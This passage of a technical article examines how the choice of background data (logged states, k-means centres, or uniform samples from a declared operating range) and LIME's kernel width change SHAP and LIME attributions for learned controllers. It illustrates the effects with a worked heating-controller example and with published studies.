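| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 0.50 × N^−0.51 | 0.38 × N^−0.71 | 0.15 and 0.07 |
| Walker (two legs) | 17 | 0.42 × N^−0.47 | 0.36 × N^−0.64 | 0.14 and 0.08 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 0.23 × N^−0.49 | 0.15 × N^−0.57 | 0.07 and 0.04 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | 0.23 × N^−0.44 | 0.12 × N^−0.43 | 0.08 and 0.04 |

With random sampling, every exponent is close to −0.5, so the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of N, as it does for averages of independent draws. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many states. With clustering, the error shrank faster as N grew in five of the six tasks. For the ant, it shrank no faster but was throughout about half as large as with random sampling.

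Engelhardt and colleagues used the standard deviation of the attributions themselves as the threshold for tolerable errors. With five or more background states, the errors were clearly below this threshold in all six tasks. They call this surprising, since filling in many missing inputs at once might seem to require far more data.

The threshold is lenient, however. Five states are enough to see the broad pattern of the attributions, but may not be enough to decide which of two inputs with similar attributions matters more. The fitted law gives an error of about 0.23 for the lunar lander with five randomly sampled states, so two inputs whose attributions differ by less than that could easily swap ranks.

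Engelhardt and colleagues recommend choosing background states by clustering rather than sampling, because clustering took tens of seconds at most, while explaining the 1,000 states took hours for the larger robots. Explanation time was not proportional to the number of background states. For the ant, raising that number from 1 to 1,000 increased the time by less than a factor of ten.

All these figures measure how well a few states represent one pool of on-policy data. The experiment did not compare pools, so it doesn't show whether an engineer should use training data, last winter's records or another controller's log. The error would fall in the same way as more states were sampled from a long record of cold days. In the heating example, if that record had the same averages as the two logged days, the attributions would converge to 0 and −0.10.

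### Why other researchers recommend far more

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, advise using as large a background as possible, and even considering the whole training set. They studied a neural network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital, using records of 44,918 admissions. They drew random backgrounds of 100 to 1,000 patients, repeated the draw 100 times at each size, and recorded how much the attributions and the ranking of the 21 inputs changed between draws.

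When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 patients, the variance of the attributions, summed over the patients explained, fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 325 to 23 for platelet count. The square-root law predicts a tenfold drop, because variance is the square of the error. The actual drops ranged from about fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium, so the hospital results are broadly consistent with the robot results.

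The two studies disagree mainly about what counts as good enough. Engelhardt and colleagues accept an error that is small compared with the spread of the attributions, while Yuan and colleagues want the same ranking every time. When Yuan and colleagues divided the ranking into quarters and checked whether the same inputs fell into each quarter, agreement between draws was already 0.87 out of 1 with 100 patients and rose to 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, which checks whether neighbouring inputs stay in the same order, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The inputs at the top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than those in the middle.

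The background sizes tested in the two studies also hardly overlap. The smallest background in the hospital study has 100 rows, and the robots' errors were already small at that size. The hospital results therefore don't contradict the finding that five or ten states can show a broad pattern.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that ranking errors can persist even with a large background. Using a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, they explained the same predictions of one neural network five times, each time with a different random background. With 100 background rows, the three highest-ranked inputs differed in 49% of the comparisons between runs. With 1,600 rows, they still differed in 19%. The attributions changed little, but many were so close together that small changes were enough to reorder them.

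The right background size depends on what the engineer wants to conclude. According to ModelOriented, a background typically has 50 to 500 rows. An engineer can check whether that is enough by repeating the explanation with several random samples, each drawn with a different seed. If the heating controller's attributions are 0.125 and 0.10 and each moves by 0.03 between samples, the engineer can conclude that both inputs raised the output, but not which one mattered more.

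Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a trial run with 100 background rows and scaling the time in proportion to the planned number of rows. Judging by the ant's timings, this can considerably overestimate the running time, so a second trial with a larger background is worth the few extra minutes.

### When a cluster centre never occurred

The k-means method starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned states, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The final centres are averages, so they may not resemble any of the states in their groups.

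A controller might read the hour of the day and the strength of the sunshine. Sunshine in watts per square metre runs into the hundreds, while the hour only goes up to 23, so k-means on the raw numbers groups states mainly by sunshine. The dark hours from 18:00 to 05:00 can then fall into one cluster. Their average hour is 11.5, so the cluster's centre describes complete darkness shortly before noon.

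The k-means routine documented in Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans module*, which is based on SHAP's own, rounds each input of a centre to the nearest value in the data. This keeps an on/off valve from being 0.4 open. But because the routine rounds each input separately, a centre may still combine values that never appear together in the records, such as 11:00 and darkness.

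For a linear controller, using such centres as the background gives the same attributions as the full data, apart from small shifts from rounding, if each centre is weighted by the size of its cluster. The attributions depend on the background only through the mean of each input, and the weighted centres have the same mean as the full data. In the heating log, the mild days have their centre at (0, 15) and the cold days at (1, −5), though neither state occurred. The attributions are 0.25 and 0.30 relative to the first centre, and 0 and −0.10 relative to the second. Their averages are 0.125 and 0.10, the same as with the full log.

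Attributions computed from a summary of the data depend on how much weight each point gets. *EMS Coreset* (2026), which tests summaries of 64 points against full training sets, uses the weighted form of Merrick and Taly's averaging result, in which each point counts according to its weight. Suppose the heating log contained three times as many mild days as cold ones, with the same two centres. The correct attributions would be 0.1875 for the room and 0.20 for the weather. If the software counts both centres equally, it returns 0.125 and 0.10, which halves the weather's attribution and reverses the order of the two inputs. Hwang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP applies the cluster weights but that Permutation SHAP, another method in the same library, counts all centres equally.

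Replacing background states with their centre can change the attributions when a controller saturates, meaning that its output reaches a limit and stays there. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and the occupants lower the set-point at night and raise it in the morning. Just after the set-point is lowered, the room is three degrees too warm and the heating is off. Just after it is raised, the room is three degrees too cold and the heating is at full output. The average output over these two states is 0.50. Their centre is a room exactly at its set-point, unlike either real state, and the output there is 0.40. For the state we are explaining, the shortfall's attribution is therefore 0.15 relative to the two real states but 0.25 relative to their centre.

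Evidence on whether this matters in practice is mixed. Engelhardt and colleagues found clustering more accurate than sampling in all their tasks, but Hwang and colleagues found the opposite on the borrower data. Attributions from k-means hardly changed between runs, yet they were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data attributions as those from random samples. For a decision tree, whose outputs are stepped, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result in 89% of cases with k-means and 6% with random sampling.

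Engelhardt and colleagues compared against 1,000 background states, whereas Hwang and colleagues compared against the entire training set. The models may also matter, because averaging is riskier where the output jumps, as it does in a decision tree, than where it changes smoothly. A controller with hard limits or on/off actions also has these jumps. For such a controller, an engineer can replace each cluster centre with the nearest recorded state, keeping the cluster weight, or draw a larger random sample. Either way, comparing a few explanations with ones computed from the full log will show whether the smaller background has distorted them.

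### Sampling whole episodes

The square-root law assumes independent draws, but consecutive states of a controller are not independent. For example, a room that is one degree too cold at noon will still be about one degree too cold at half past twelve. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that data from reinforcement learning generally lack independence because each action influences the next state.

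This makes a log look more informative than it is. Suppose each of the four states in the heating log stands for a full day of 48 identical half-hourly readings. The background then has 192 rows, but the attributions don't change. Merrick and Taly's confidence interval, which treats every row as independent, is 0.10 ± 0.03 for the weather's attribution. Treating the four days as the independent units gives a margin of 0.25, about eight times as wide. More readings from the same days would narrow the first interval without adding information about the weather.

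The remedy is to treat the episode as the unit of sampling. For a robot, an episode is one complete attempt at its task. For a heating controller, it could be a day or a week. An engineer who wants a smaller background should first select many episodes, spread over the conditions in question, and then thin out the readings within each. Ten readings from each of thirty days represent a winter better than 300 consecutive readings, which cover less than a week.

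Leaving out one episode at a time shows how much the explanation depends on each one. In the heating log, the weather's attribution falls from 0.10 to 0 without the warmest day and rises to 0.20 without the coldest. A random sample of the 192 rows would almost never reveal this dependence, because it would nearly always include readings from all four days.

Including the explained state in the background pulls every attribution towards zero, because a state compared with itself has attributions of zero. Without the state (1, 0), the heating log gives a base value of 0.35 and attributions of 0.17 for the room and 0.13 for the weather. One reading makes little difference in a long log, but in a short one the whole day that contains the explained state has to be removed, because the readings just before and after it are almost identical to it.

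## Sampling the background from a declared operating range

Before a controller enters service, there may be no logs to build a background from. Even logs from a running controller can show almost no change in an input if control is good or the set-point is constant. An engineer can avoid both problems by sampling background states from the declared range. The simplest way is to draw each input independently and uniformly between its limits.

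### Where the limits come from

Two engineers can correctly declare different ranges for the same input, because a declared range can describe the instrument, the plant, the simulator or the intended use. An outdoor sensor may be accurate from −20 to 40 °C. The 8 bar limit in the tool factory is a technical limit of the plant. The set-points of 19 to 21 °C in the Madrid project are bounds of the simulation, and only this third range describes what the controller was trained on.

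In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) asks developers to define a machine-learning component's operating range as an "operational design domain", the set of operating parameters, with their ranges, for which the component is designed. These ranges can be narrower than those of the whole system, and in exceptional cases wider. EASA also allows one parameter's range to depend on another's value, and tells developers to pay attention to infeasible corner cases.

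The guidance does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so for many learned controllers it can serve only as a model. It also doesn't explain how to define these domains, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) proposes a table format for doing so. The rules are still developing. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports a first regulatory proposal in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving toward requirements for specific domains.

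### Why limits do not fix a distribution

EASA lists the representativeness of the data as a requirement separate from the ranges. The distinction matters for SHAP because an attribution depends on how often each background value occurs, and a range specifies only the limits.

Suppose the heating controller's declared range is 0 to 2.4 degrees for the indoor shortfall e and 0 to 20 °C for the outdoor temperature w. The output then stays between 0 and 1 without clipping, so the formula for linear controllers applies and the attributions depend on the background only through the mean of each input. The state to explain is still e = 1, w = 0, with an output of 0.65. Depending on the distribution, the mean shortfall could be anywhere from 0 to 2.4 degrees, so the shortfall's attribution, 0.25 × (1 − mean), could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.25. The outdoor temperature's attribution could be anywhere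 from 0 to 0.40. The limits therefore don't determine which input matters more, or even whether the cold room raised or lowered the output.

Uniform sampling answers these questions by assumption. The background it produces depends on the quantity the engineer uses to declare the range, so the choice isn't neutral. If a controller reads wind speed and the range is 0 to 10 metres per second, the uniform mean is 5. If it reads the power of the wind, which grows with the cube of the speed, the same limits become 0 to 1,000 and the uniform mean is 500, which corresponds to a speed of about 7.9. The second reference is a much windier day, although the weather and the limits are the same.

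Drawing the inputs independently is a second assumption. It makes a severe frost as likely with a warm room as with a cold one.

### The midpoint becomes the reference

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) shows how uniform background sampling changes the attributions for a model that adds up its four inputs. The inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 10. With a single background state of four zeros, the attributions equal the inputs. With 100 background states drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, the base value is 20.36 and the attributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.

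Each input has a coefficient of 1 and a background mean close to 5, the midpoint of the range, so the linear formula gives inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 attributions close to −4, −3, −2 and −1. The differences from these values are sampling error. All four attributions are negative because all four inputs lie below the midpoint, and the largest input gets the smallest attribution in absolute terms because it is nearest to 5.

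Geada and colleagues say the second set of attributions is correct but less intuitive, and that it poorly reflects how the model works. They concede that choosing zeros requires knowing the model's inner workings in advance.

The midpoint also sets the reference for the heating controller with the range of 0 to 2.4 degrees and 0 to 20 °C, which we can call the narrow box. The base value is the average output over the box:

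base value = 1/(2.4 × 20) × ∫₀^2.4 ∫₀^20 (0.40 + 0.25e − 0.02w) dw de = 0.40 + 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.50

The attributions are 0.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.05 for the shortfall and −0.02 × (0 − 10) = 0.20 for the outdoor temperature. The shortfall has a negative attribution, even though the room is one degree too cold and the controller heats more the colder the room is, because the midpoint of the range is a shortfall of 1.2 degrees. In the log of four states, the mean shortfall was 0.5 degrees, so the attribution was 0.125.

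The declared upper limit can therefore determine the sign of the attribution, even if nobody expects the room to reach that limit. If the engineer had declared a maximum shortfall of 1.6 degrees instead of 2.4, the midpoint would be 0.8 degrees and the attribution would be +0.05.

### The width determines how much saturation enters the average

Suppose the engineer declares a wide box, with e from −10 to 10 degrees and w from −20 to 40 °C. The clip now matters, so we have to calculate the average for each set of known inputs.

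Take one outdoor temperature first, and write b = 0.02(20 − w) for its contribution to the output. As the shortfall rises from −10 to 10, the output stays at 0 until e = −4b, climbs to 1 over the next four degrees, and then stays at 1. The area under this curve is a triangle of ½ × 4 × 1 = 2 plus a rectangle of 10 − (4 − 4b) = 6 + 4b. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average output at that outdoor temperature:

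(1/20) ∫₋₁₀^10 clip(0.25e + b, 0, 1) de = (8 + 4b)/20 = 0.4 + 0.2b

The four averages follow:

- With nothing known, b averages 0.2 over the range of outdoor temperatures, so v(none) = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44.
- With w = 0 known, b is 0.4, so v(w) = 0.48.
- With e = 1 known, the output is 0.65 − 0.02w before clipping. It is 1 for the 2.5 degrees below −17.5 °C, falls steadily to 0 over the next 50 degrees, and is 0 for the rest. This gives v(e) = (2.5 + 25)/60 ≈ 0.458.
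- With both known, the output is 0.65.

The Shapley formula then gives

φ(e) = ½(0.458 − 0.44) + ½(0.65 − 0.48) ≈ 0.094

φ(w) = ½(0.48 − 0.44) + ½(0.65 − 0.458) ≈ 0.116

| Background | Base value | Attribution of e | Attribution of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four logged states | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Narrow box | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wide box | 0.44 | 0.094 | 0.116 |

The explanation of the same decision differs across the three backgrounds. With the log as the background, both inputs raise the output, and the room matters slightly more. With the narrow box, only the weather raises it. With the wide box, both raise it again, but the weather matters slightly more.

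The midpoint doesn't explain the result for the wide box. Its midpoint is (0, 10), one of the logged states, which on its own gave 0.25 to the room and 0.20 to the weather. To separate the effect of width from that of the midpoint, we can keep w between 0 and 20 °C and widen the range of e evenly around zero:

| Range of e | Background states with heating off or at full output | Base value | Attribution of e | Attribution of w |
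|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 0% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| −2 to 2 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| −10 to 10 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| −20 to 20 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The midpoint is the same in every row, but the room's attribution falls by nearly three-quarters, to below the weather's. As the range widens, more of the background consists of rooms so hot or cold that the heating is off or at full output. The base value drifts towards 0.5 because about half of the states are at each extreme, and the attributions no longer compare the state being explained with a normal day.

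A wide range also makes the estimate noisier. With 100 random states, the standard error of the base value is about 0.02 in the narrow box and more than twice that in the wide one.

### Combinations that physics rules out

The wide box includes a state in which the room is 10 °C below its set-point while it is 40 °C outside. With a set-point of 20 °C, the room would be at 10 °C, and a house without cooling cannot stay that much colder than the outdoor air. If we apply this rule strictly and drop every state in which the room is colder than the outdoor air, we remove a third of the box, including every state with an outdoor temperature above 30 °C.

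With the remaining two-thirds as the background, the base value is 0.42, and the attributions are about 0.226 for the room and 0.004 for the weather, compared with 0.094 and 0.116 in the full box. Most of the change occurs because the impossible states all had warm weather. Removing them lowers the average outdoor temperature from 10 °C to about 0.4 °C, almost the same as in the state being explained. Nearly all of the weather's attribution in the full box therefore came from summer days with implausibly cold rooms.

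Filtering the background doesn't remove every impossible input, because marginal SHAP still mixes values from different states. For example, it can combine a one-degree shortfall with 25 °C outside. Conditional SHAP avoids such mixtures but requires information about how the inputs vary together, which the limits don't provide.

For real controllers, the gap between the box and the recorded states can be far larger. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The ranges it considers are relative altitudes of up to 1,500 feet either way, vertical speeds of up to 3,200 feet per minute either way, and up to 60 seconds until the aircraft are closest. Dividing these ranges into equal bins gave 192,000 combinations.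 The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier test scenarios fell into only 6,455 of them, or 3.36%. If an engineer drew 1,000 background states uniformly from this box, about 34 would fall into combinations that the scenarios had reached.

The scenarios were not designed to cover the box, so an empty bin may still describe a possible encounter. Stefani and colleagues used the physics of the encounter to cut the list to 76,416 combinations. One rule removes combinations in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to come dangerously close in the time left, and another removes those in which they are already moving apart. These rules also remove encounters that are possible but not dangerous, including more than two-thirds of the combinations that occur in the data (4,454 of 6,455). The shortened list suits safety testing, but as a SHAP background it would leave out many routine encounters,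 so SHAP would compare each piece of advice only with what the system does in threatening ones.

Stefani and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of dependence between inputs. Some follow from physical laws and can be written as exact rules, like the one for the house without cooling. Others are statistical, such as the tendency of rooms to be colder in cold weather, and have to be estimated from data. An engineer without logs can apply the physical rules to a uniform sample but has no data for estimating the statistical dependences.

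### Random states in the compressed-air study

Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 randomly sampled states as the background for their compressor controller and explained its actions in 120 further random states. Each state contains the tank pressure, one or more forecasts of air demand, and the current level of each compressor. They added up the controller's outputs for all the compressors and explained the total.

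The paper doesn't state the ranges from which these states were sampled, or whether the sampling was uniform. The appendices contain the formulas and training settings but no sampling limits. The only hint is the description of one chart, where the normalised pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3. The network also has a memory component, and the paper doesn't state what the memory contained when the controller received a random state with no history.

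Bezold and colleagues checked the SHAP ranking against gradients, which measure how much the output changes for a very small change in one input. They averaged the absolute gradients over 800 random states for each of four versions of the controller, with one or three compressors and one, three or five demand forecasts. Both methods ranked pressure first in every version. They largely agreed on the rest of the order, except in the version with three compressors and three forecasts. There, SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor above the nearest forecast, while the gradients ranked that forecast above all the compressor levels.

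Bezold and colleagues suggest that interactions between inputs make the compressor levels more prominent in the larger versions. The sampling ranges are another possible cause, because they affect the two methods differently. For a linear controller explained on uniform samples from its own background range, the mean absolute attribution of an input is

mean |φᵢ| = |aᵢ| × (width of the range) / 4

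In the narrow box this gives 0.15 for the shortfall and 0.10 for the outdoor temperature. If we halve the shortfall's range, to between 0 and 1.2 degrees, its value drops to 0.075, below the outdoor temperature's, but the gradients stay at 0.25 and 0.02. Without the ranges, a reader cannot tell whether they had a similar effect on the compressor results. The agreement in the other versions does not validate the choice of states either, because both analyses used random states and unrealistic ones could have influenced both.

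The study also includes a controller that had completed only five training iterations. SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor highest, ahead of pressure and demand. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only once a controller has learned something sensible. That seems too strong, because SHAP describes the function the network computes, and a barely trained network may well respond mostly to an irrelevant input. An engineer who didn't know how long the controller had trained would find that ranking a useful warning.

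Some of the charts show the midpoint effect. Across nine combinations of low, nominal and high pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%, the forecast's attribution was strongly negative at 0% and strongly positive at 100%, as the linear formula predicts when the reference lies somewhere in the middle of the range. In a factory that usually runs near full demand, a background sampled from operating states would give a high forecast a much smaller positive attribution.

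Bezold and colleagues give the ranges for their separate sweeps, which went past normal demand and the 8 bar limit. In each sweep, they held the pressure at one of five values and raised the demand forecast. At the lower pressures, the controller increased its output as demand rose, and in the versions with three compressors, the output jumped as more machines came on. These curves need no background because they show the action itself, not its difference from an average, so they are easier to interpret than SHAP values from the same extreme states would be.

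This study could have used logged states as the background. The factory supplied about two weeks of measurements at five-second intervals, roughly 240,000 records, and the new controller ran on a recorded day of demand. Repeating the SHAP analysis with the states from that run as the background would have shown how much the rankings depended on the random states.

### When uniform sampling is worth using

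Uniform sampling includes conditions that are rare in operation or have not happened yet. Even a long log from a mild winter contains no severe frost. Sampling from the range also restores variation that good control or fixed settings have removed from the log. In the Madrid house, drawing the set-points from 19 to 21 °C would let SHAP detect a response that constant set-points hide, provided the explained state had a set-point away from the background mean. Anyone with the controller and the list of limits can also reproduce the background without confidential plant records.

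However, the method gives the rarest conditions as much weight as the most common ones. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in safety testing, where weighting all bins equally can direct effort toward improbable situations. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. A uniformly drawn value has a 0.8 chance of avoiding both the lowest and the highest tenth of its range. The chance that all seven inputs of the simulated car do so is 0.8⁷, or 21%. For the four-legged robot's 27 inputs, it is 0.24%, so almost every background state has at least one input near a limit.

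Uniform sampling therefore suits questions about the design, such as which inputs the controller responds to anywhere in its permitted range. It is a poor basis for telling an operator why the heating is higher than usual, because it treats all states in the range as equally likely, whether or not they are usual. If an engineer has to use it for this before any logs exist, ranges based on typical conditions are better than ranges based on the sensors' limits.

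Geada and colleagues offer a way to choose the background by the model's output. Their software searches for states in which the model produces an output that the user specifies, and uses those states as the background. For a model of Californian house prices, they specified the lowest price in the training data. Nearly all the attributions were then positive, since almost everything about a typical house raises its price above that minimum. The search still needs an upper and a lower limit for each numerical input, so this method uses the declared range to limit the search instead of sampling from it.

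### Calculating a range of attributions

If the distribution is uncertain, one can calculate how much the attributions vary across all plausible distributions. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, do this for classifiers whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. They assume that the inputs are independent, so the probabilities that each input equals 1 describe the whole distribution. The user sets a lower and an upper limit for each probability and gets an interval of possible SHAP values for each input.

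In their example, a classifier has inputs x, y and z and returns 1 if at most one of them is 1. For the case in which all three are 0, the SHAP value of z is

φ(z) = (1/6) × p_z × (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y)

where p_x, p_y and p_z are the three probabilities. With p_x and p_y at ½ and p_z at ¾, z receives 0.25 and the other two receive 0.1875 each. If p_z drops to ¼, z receives about 0.08 and the others about 0.15. The classifier and the case are unchanged, but z has gone from most to least important.

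The formula contains no squares or higher powers of any probability, and Cifuentes and colleagues prove that this holds for every such classifier. If we vary one probability and fix the others, the SHAP value therefore changes linearly and is highest at one end of the permitted range. The same is true of each probability, so the highest and lowest SHAP values always occur at the corners, where every probability is at one of its limits. If p_x lies between ⅓ and ½, p_y is 1, and p_z lies between ⅓ and ⅔, checking the corners gives an interval for z from 5/36 to 8/27, or about 0.14 to 0.30.

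The number of corners doubles with every input, and there is probably no general shortcut. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a SHAP value can exceed a given threshold is NP-complete even for decision trees, which means it belongs to a large class of problems with no known fast method. This holds although computing a single SHAP value for a decision tree is fast when the inputs are independent and their distribution is known.

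A test of the approach used the Californian housing data, with eight inputs converted to 0 or 1 and a decision tree as the model. Each probability was estimated from five random subsets of the data, and the spread of the estimates set its limits. Of the 20 cases explained, 10 had a complete ranking of the inputs that depended on the choice of distribution, even with subsets of 12.8% of the data. With subsets of 6.4%, the top three inputs changed with the distribution in 4 cases.

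Overlapping intervals don't always mean an uncertain order. In one case, the interval for the age of the houses overlapped those of three other inputs, yet age ranked above all three at every corner. The two values in each comparison depend on the same distribution, so they rise and fall together. Settling the order of two inputs requires finding the range of the difference between their values.

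Two other interval methods deal with uncertainty in the model, not in the background, so their intervals would not reveal a badly chosen operating range. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) derives intervals from predictions that are imprecise because training data were scarce. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) derives them from how much a few additional samples could change a decision tree's outputs.

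Controllers usually have continuous inputs, which a single probability cannot describe. The corner argument still works if the engineer names a few candidate distributions for each input and keeps the inputs independent, because marginal SHAP values also change along a straight line as one candidate is gradually blended into another. For the heating controller, the candidates could be the narrow and the wide range of each input, which makes four combinations:

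| Range of e | Range of w | Attribution of e | Attribution of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 20 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 2.4 | −20 to 40 | −0.046 | 0.196 |
| −10 to 10 | 0 to 20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| −10 to 10 | −20 to 40 | 0.094 | 0.116 |

For every blend of these candidates, the room's attribution lies between −0.05 and 0.094 and the weather's between 0.116 and 0.20. The weather ranks higher in all four rows and therefore for every blend, but the room's attribution could be positive or negative. The range of e causes nearly all the variation, so that is the limit to establish more carefully. The four logged states give the opposite order, 0.125 for the room and 0.10 for the weather. This is possible because they are not a blend of the candidates, and an interval covers only the distributions that the engineer thought to include.

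## How LIME's samples and kernel width shape its explanation

LIME depends on background data even though it is meant to describe how a controller behaves near the state being explained. The standard software generates samples from statistics of the training data. The engineer also has to choose the kernel width, which sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from that state.

### The fit and the kernel

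LIME runs the controller on many altered states, weights the results by distance and fits a linear model, whose coefficients are the attributions. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, write the fit as a search for the linear model g that minimises

(1/n) Σ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the controller, xᵢ is one of the n altered states, and zᵢ is the simplified version of it that the linear model receives. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated models. The weight πᵢ comes from the kernel

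πᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / (2ν²))

where dᵢ is the distance from the state being explained and ν is the kernel width. A sample one width away has a weight of 0.61, and a sample three widths away has a weight of 0.01.

According to the LIME package's documentation, an explanation contains at most ten inputs by default, so it would leave out at least 17 of the four-legged robot's 27. When the limit is above six, the package first fits a model to all the inputs, then keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and input value. If the engineer has turned off the binning described below, the package measures each input value as its difference from the training mean. An input at its training mean then has a product of zero and can be left out, even if the controller responds strongly to it.

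Unlike SHAP attributions, LIME coefficients don't have to add up to the difference between the action and a base value.

### What the package takes from the training data

By default, the package divides each input's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each bin, it records the mean, the spread, the lower and upper limits, and the share of the data. It then draws 5,000 samples. For each input separately, it picks a bin according to these shares and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.

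The linear model receives a 1 or a 0 instead of these values, where 1 means that the input is in the same bin as in the state being explained. The coefficient therefore measures how the action differs between this bin and all the others, rather than the slope of the action with respect to the input.

For the heating log, LIME's default settings give about 0.25 for the indoor shortfall and 0.13 for the outdoor temperature. The logged shortfalls are 0 and 1 degree, so the comparison covers one degree, at 0.25 per degree. The outdoor temperature of 0 °C has its own bin, and the other three bins average 6.7 °C, which gives −0.02 × (0 − 6.7) = 0.13. SHAP gave smaller values for the same log, 0.125 and 0.10, because its average includes the bin that holds the explained state. So with default settings, LIME is closer to SHAP than to a description of local slopes.

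The default kernel doesn't make the explanation much more local. Its width is 0.75√d for a controller with d inputs, and a sample's distance is the square root of the number of inputs that fall in a different bin from the instance being explained. Even if every input is in a different bin, the sample's weight is exp(−d / (2 × 0.75² × d)) = 0.41, which is the minimum for any d.

Published descriptions of this default disagree. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as 0.75d, and their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), gives √(0.75d). For 27 inputs, these formulas produce widths of 20 and 4.5, while 0.75√d produces 3.9, so an engineer should report the numerical width and not just "the default".

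The LIME package has an option to centre the samples on the state being explained instead of on the mean of the data. In *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's source file, this option has an effect only when the engineer has turned off the bins. If the bins are left on, the samples still come from the whole range of the training data. Once they are off, LIME draws the samples from an unbounded bell curve, so some can fall outside that range.

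The samples of a constant input always fall into the same bin, so LIME, like SHAP, assigns it zero attribution. When the package converts bins back into values, it also returns 0 for this input instead of the constant. A set-point recorded as 20 °C throughout would therefore reach the controller as 0 °C in nearly every sample, which would distort the coefficients of the other inputs. Printing a few of the samples sent to the controller is enough to catch this.

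### Supplying limits in place of data

The LIME package accepts summary statistics in place of training data. According to the documentation, these must include means, spreads, minimums, maximums, and the possible values and their frequencies. A declared range gives only each input's minimum and maximum, so the engineer has to invent the rest. The simplest way is to draw states uniformly from the range and pass them to the package as if they were training data.

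For the narrow box, with shortfalls of 0 to 2.4 degrees and outdoor temperatures of 0 to 20 °C, this produces bins 0.6 degrees and 5 °C wide. The explained shortfall of 1 degree falls into the second bin, where the mean shortfall is 0.9 degrees. The other three bins average 1.3 degrees, so the coefficient for the shortfall is 0.25 × (0.9 − 1.3) = −0.10. The coefficient for the outdoor temperature is 0.20. As with SHAP, the cold room appears to lower the heating output.

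If the engineer turns the bins off, LIME can draw samples outside the declared limits. Two common remedies are clipping, which moves each stray value to the nearest limit, and rejection, which discards the sample and draws another.

The effect of clipping depends on where in the program it happens. Suppose the samples for w come from a bell curve centred on 0 °C, the lower limit of the narrow box, so half of them fall below it. An engineer might clip the samples inside the function to which the package passes them to run the controller, but the linear model would still receive the original values. For half of the samples, the recorded temperature would then vary while the output stayed the same, so the fitted slope would be −0.01 instead of −0.02. Clipping the samples before both the controller and the linear model receive them gives the correct slope.

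Rejection also preserves the slope of a linear controller, but it leaves only samples warmer than the state being explained. If the controller behaves differently above and below freezing, the explanation would describe only its behavior above freezing. That is reasonable if frost really is outside the permitted range, but misleading if someone set the limit carelessly.

### A wider range flattens the slope

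We can separate the effect of the sampling range from that of the bins by turning the bins off, holding the outdoor temperature at 0 °C and weighting all samples equally. If we sample e uniformly between −1 and 2 degrees, the output ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 without reaching a limit, and the fitted slope equals the controller's slope of 0.25.

If e varies between −10 and 10 degrees, the heating is off below −1.6 and at full output above 2.4, so 80% of the samples are on flat stretches. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Since e averages zero, this is

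slope = ( (1/20) ∫₋₁₀^10 e × u de ) / (20²/12) = 2.46 / 33.3 = 0.074

The fit can look good even when the slope is wrong. Here the slope is less than a third of the true one, yet the line accounts for 84% of the variation in the output, a score that the package reports with each explanation. The package also returns the linear model's prediction for the explained state, which is 0.55 here, while the controller's output is 0.65. A gap of this size is a better warning than the score.

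A kernel can undo the damage by giving the distant samples little weight. With the kernel above and evenly spread samples, the fitted slope is 0.25 multiplied by the share of the total weight on the stretch where the heating is neither off nor at full output:

| Kernel width | Fitted slope | Equally weighted samples that would be as informative as 5,000 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.074 | 5,000 |
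| 2 degrees | 0.165 | about 1,770 |
| 1 degree | 0.229 | about 890 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.249 | about 440 |

The last column shows that narrow kernels waste most of the samples, and the waste multiplies with the number of inputs. If three inputs each had a kernel one-fortieth as wide as their range, as in the last row, 5,000 samples would count as only three or four, and the coefficients would change from run to run. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, mentions an alternative that merges sampling and weighting by drawing more samples near the explained state. This uses the controller runs more efficiently, but the engineer still has to decide how near the samples should be.

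### How scaling changes the order

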